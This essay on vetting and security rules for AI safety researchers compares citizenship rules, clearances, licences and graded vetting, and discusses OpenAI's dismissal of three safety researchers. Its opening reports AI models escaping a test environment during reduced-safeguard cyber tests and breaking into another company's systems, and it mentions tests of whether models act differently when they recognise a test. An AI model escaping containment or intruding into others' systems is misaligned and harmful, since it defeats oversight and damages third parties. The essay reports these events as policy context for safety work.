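Dangerous-capability tests are the clearest case. Testers ask a model for help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and judge how much its answers would help a real attacker. They may have to weaken the model's safeguards, because a refusal would hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cyber tests with reduced safeguards in which models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Testers may therefore handle a model more dangerous than the public version and answers that nobody should publish.

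Other staff study unreleased models but don't ask them about weapons. They may check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether its written reasoning (its chain of thought) still reliably indicates what it will do. They need access to the model but usually not a copy of its weights.

The security case is strongest for the few jobs that require handling the weights or being able to switch off safeguards. Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a design, which it needed enormous factories to use, but someone who steals weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it.

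Much safety research needs none of this access. Researchers can test their methods on models that anyone can download, then publish the results. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a position paper on monitoring chains of thought that they started before joining OpenAI, with contributors from across the industry. But open work can become sensitive during a project, since a method for testing safeguards may also show people how to remove them.

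### Citizens only, clearances or licences

A company could limit sensitive work to American citizens, which is simple and avoids a problem peculiar to AI. Nobody can check a model's answer for controlled military data before the model writes it, the way a satellite engineer can check a drawing before showing it to a colleague. If the answer contains such data, the company may have made an illegal export to a foreign tester. A citizens-only rule would also have kept Linwei Ding, the Chinese engineer convicted of stealing Google's secrets, away from the files he copied. But the rule would exclude permanent residents, which export law gives no reason to do because it treats them like citizens. It also wouldn't stop an American like Theodore Hall, who spied at Los Alamos.

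Government clearances would add checks that a company can't make for itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, considers offering clearances to AI staff in sensitive jobs even if they have no federal contract. The government would keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases after granting a clearance. It could also share classified intelligence about threats to the companies, and Anthropic has asked for faster clearances for this purpose. Cleared testers might design better tests of AI weapons risks if officials told them which steps had been difficult in real weapons programmes.

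Clearances exclude non-citizens too, and applicants have to wait for them. The agency that runs the checks had a substantial backlog in 2025, though AI may since have shortened it. Cleared staff would also need secure rooms to handle some intelligence and could not share it with most of their colleagues.

Under person-by-person licensing, an official reads a foreign employee's résumé, judges the risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people, and can attach conditions to an approval. This gives the company legal certainty and the employee an individual decision, but a company with 50 such employees needs 50 licences and has to wait for each.

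### How graded vetting would work

In July 2026, soon after the government's 18-day restriction on two Anthropic models, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a fourth approach in Just Security. The more harm an employee's access could do, the more deeply the employee would be vetted. The vetting would be part of a technology control plan, which defence companies, chip makers and universities already use. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

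A company would first work out which jobs could expose someone to controlled information, then check the people in each job according to their access.

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Citizenship or immigration status, and a search of official lists |
| Questions to unreleased models, or biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber tests | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing personal contacts and business or financial ties |
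| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and the factors that officials weigh for a clearance, such as foreign influence and financial trouble |

Next, the company would record staff prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. Companies in other industries usually record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. These records would help the company detect misuse and report its own violations. Finally, the company would apply for licences for the foreign staff who still needed access to controlled material.

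Chinese nationals are especially hard to employ on safety teams because the State Department's policy is to deny them licences, and a company can't always predict whether State Department or Commerce Department rules will cover a model's answer. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that companies would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, but not from using the models in general. Some risk would remain, because a model might give such an answer during an ordinary test, and the company would learn this from its records only after the employee had read it.

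The review of contacts could also work much like a nationality test. A researcher with parents in Chengdu, even one who is an American citizen, probably calls them every week and visits when possible, and these are the contacts the review is meant to find. Spies are so rare that almost everyone flagged would be innocent, as in the National Research Council's polygraph example. A follow-up conversation does little harm, but automatic exclusion would bring back the nationality rule that graded vetting is meant to replace.

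California law also makes vetting harder. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists vetting among the ways agencies may help AI companies. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

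That would solve the legal problem, but employees could again lose work because of evidence they never saw, as the engineer William Greene did. Khawam and Schnabel don't propose an appeal, but their scheme would need one, preferably to someone outside both the company and the agency that made the recommendation.

### Lessons from other industries

In a RAND study, Mitch and colleagues compared seven sets of security rules for private organisations, covering chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, card payments, classified contracts and unclassified defence information. They found that such rules worked less well when the body in charge lacked legal power, expertise or staff. For example, the federal scheme for approving cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved ones. Similarly, if vetting is slow at an AI company, managers in a hurry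 might let people start before their checks are complete.

The closest precedent for screening AI staff comes from chemical plants, which had to check employees against the government's terrorist watch list until the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. The checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could check AI staff in a similar way, without granting a clearance, and tell the company only whether each person passed. Such checks could cover foreign nationals, although a full background investigation of this kind would need new legal authority.

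Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which rules work best, because too little information about the organisations' security is public. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. They judged that mandatory federal standards would best protect against foreign governments but burden companies the most.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. There is a good economic argument for this, because the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model, while a company that slows down to improve its security may lose ground to its rivals. The companies are taking the threat from foreign governments seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence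 to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Strider's chief executive said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, though Strider sells security services and benefits from such warnings.

The government can take responsibility for security without imposing a nationality rule. It could test a company's defences by attacking them, as a team from the federal cybersecurity agency did to another agency over eight months. Such tests help regardless of the staff's nationalities. But federal testing teams are short of people, and the cybersecurity agency lost some of its testing staff in 2025.

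### An invented team of 30

Suppose a company is setting up a team of 30 safety researchers, who could all start on the same day. The numbers in this example are assumptions.

| Task | US citizens | Permanent residents | British and Indian visa holders | Chinese visa holders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Behaviour tests on unreleased models | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
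| Biology tests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cyber tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Weights and safeguards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 30 |

The company treats every job except open research as sensitive, and nobody starts a sensitive job before their checks are complete. The other assumptions are:

- **Citizens only:** citizens start at once, and nobody else can do sensitive work.
- **Clearances:** each takes six months, and every citizen gets one.
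- **Licences:** the government requires one for any visa holder who uses an unreleased model. Licences take four months for British and Indian staff and eight for Chinese staff. The two Chinese researchers in the biology and cyber tests are refused.
- **Graded vetting:** a review of contacts takes one month and the deepest check takes two, and everyone passes. Only visa holders in the biology and cyber tests need licences, which take as long as before and produce the same two refusals.

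The next table shows how many people could do each sensitive task after three months and after nine.

| Task (number of jobs) | Citizens only | Clearances | Licences | Graded vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tests (11) | 4, then 4 | 0, then 4 | 6, then 11 | 11, then 11 |
| Biology tests (5) | 2, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 4 |
| Cyber tests (4) | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 2, then 3 | 2, then 3 |
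| Weights and safeguards (2) | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
| All sensitive jobs (22) | 8, then 8 | 0, then 8 | 13, then 20 | 18, then 20 |

A citizens-only rule would exclude 14 of the 22 people in sensitive jobs. It would leave one person to do cyber tests meant for four, with no colleague to check the results. Requiring clearances would eventually leave the same eight people, and no sensitive testing could begin for six months.

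Graded vetting and licences give the same result after nine months. Graded vetting is quicker only because the five visa holders who run behaviour tests don't need licences. It would lose that advantage if the government again required a licence for all access to a model, as it did in June 2026.

The number of jobs the company calls sensitive matters as much as the type of rule. If it applied the citizens-only rule just to the biology tests, the cyber tests and the work on weights and safeguards, it would exclude 7 people instead of 14.

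The example leaves out people who resign or never apply, and any theft a rule prevents. It also assumes the company can't replace the people it loses. It could probably hire some more citizens, but perhaps not quickly in a narrow specialty, as Los Alamos found with nuclear materials in the 1990s.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A fully staffed safety team is of limited use if its members are afraid to report what they find. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Neither side has suggested that nationality played a part.

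OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

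The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and understood that senior people supported the work. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

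Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to an executive's email. She said that the company had granted it for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for this kind of investigation while one was under way. Both could be partly right. A general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear and still leave an employee unsure how much to say to an evaluator the company has invited in. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, so outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate.

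The researchers also say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They give no figures, but the fear is plausible. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly why, may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. Foreign scientists at Los Alamos reacted similarly in 1999, when nobody could tell them what counted as "sensitive".

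Wang's case could do particular harm because the next person to open the wrong message might say nothing, as staff at Los Alamos did at first about the missing hard drives in 2000. If her account is complete, she promptly reported her own mistake and still lost her job over the access that had caused it. OpenAI may have found something more serious than one accidental click, but its staff can't know that unless the company tells them.

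### Leaving room to report hazards

A confidentiality rule can protect secrets and still let people report hazards if staff know whom they may tell. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a policy could name the approved evaluators, list what staff may show them, and appoint someone to settle doubtful cases within a day or so. The boundary was similarly clear at wartime Los Alamos, where scientists spoke openly at the colloquium and said almost nothing about their work outside the laboratory.

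Employees also need a way to go over their managers' heads, like the one the Drell panel proposed for its red teams. An AI company could let its safety staff take a dispute directly to a board committee. But directors have a duty to the company, so staff should also be able to approach a government office.

Some proposals would bring outsiders into the companies permanently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI models, as it does for nuclear facilities, and that independent examiners inside the companies check the safeguards for each level. The Pentagon already stations inspectors in arms factories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies could vet these people and bind them to secrecy, which would let them accept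 outside review and still protect their secrets. But if the government insisted on clearances, the companies would lose foreign evaluators as well as foreign staff.

Companies should treat honest mistakes differently from theft and deliberate leaks. A company could promise not to dismiss anyone for an accidental breach that they report at once, while continuing to punish people who hide one. The Justice Department took a similar approach to corrected grant disclosures in 2022. Because a company could break its promise, legal protection would help too. Mitch and colleagues outline three possible sets of security rules for AI companies, and only the set that the government would enforce includes whistleblower protection. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

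Employers can still restrict what employees publish about their concerns. Details of how a model helped to design a pathogen should stay secret, and a spy might claim to be a whistleblower. An employee can tell a vetted examiner that the model gave such help without telling the public how it did so.

### Where the comparison with weapons laboratories breaks down

The design of a frontier AI company's unreleased model may be commercially valuable, dangerous in the wrong hands, embarrassing to the company, or all three. Secrecy at Hanford and Rocky Flats also hid embarrassing facts, but the government owned those plants, so Congress and the courts could eventually force it to disclose those facts. Frontier AI companies are private, and outsiders have less power to make them explain why they keep something secret.

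AI safety researchers can also change employers more easily than weapons designers could. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. A researcher excluded by one company may therefore find useful safety work elsewhere, and the field loses less than the company does. A rule covering every American company would remove many of these alternatives. China recruits actively and has approached leading researchers with no previous ties to the country, so some of the people excluded could end up helping it, as Qian Xuesen did after losing his clearance.

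Open research also makes exclusion less damaging. An AI safety researcher without a clearance can still study public models and publish the results, while a bomb designer without one had almost nothing to work on. But the most capable models are often unreleased, and a test that works on a public model may miss a danger in a stronger one. This matters most for tests that companies run before a release, because outsiders may not be able to repeat them until the public is already using the model.

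The studies that measured losses from the China Initiative years followed scientists who published their work and depended heavily on public grants. Company researchers earn private salaries, and much of their output never appears in a database, so it would be a mistake to apply the measured losses directly to AI companies. Fear spread from the few people whom officials investigated to many others, and that pattern seems more likely to carry over than the size of the effect.

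The difference between AI companies and government laboratories may also be shrinking. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". If the government classifies such measures, safety staff will need clearances to work on them, and most of their foreign colleagues won't be able to help.
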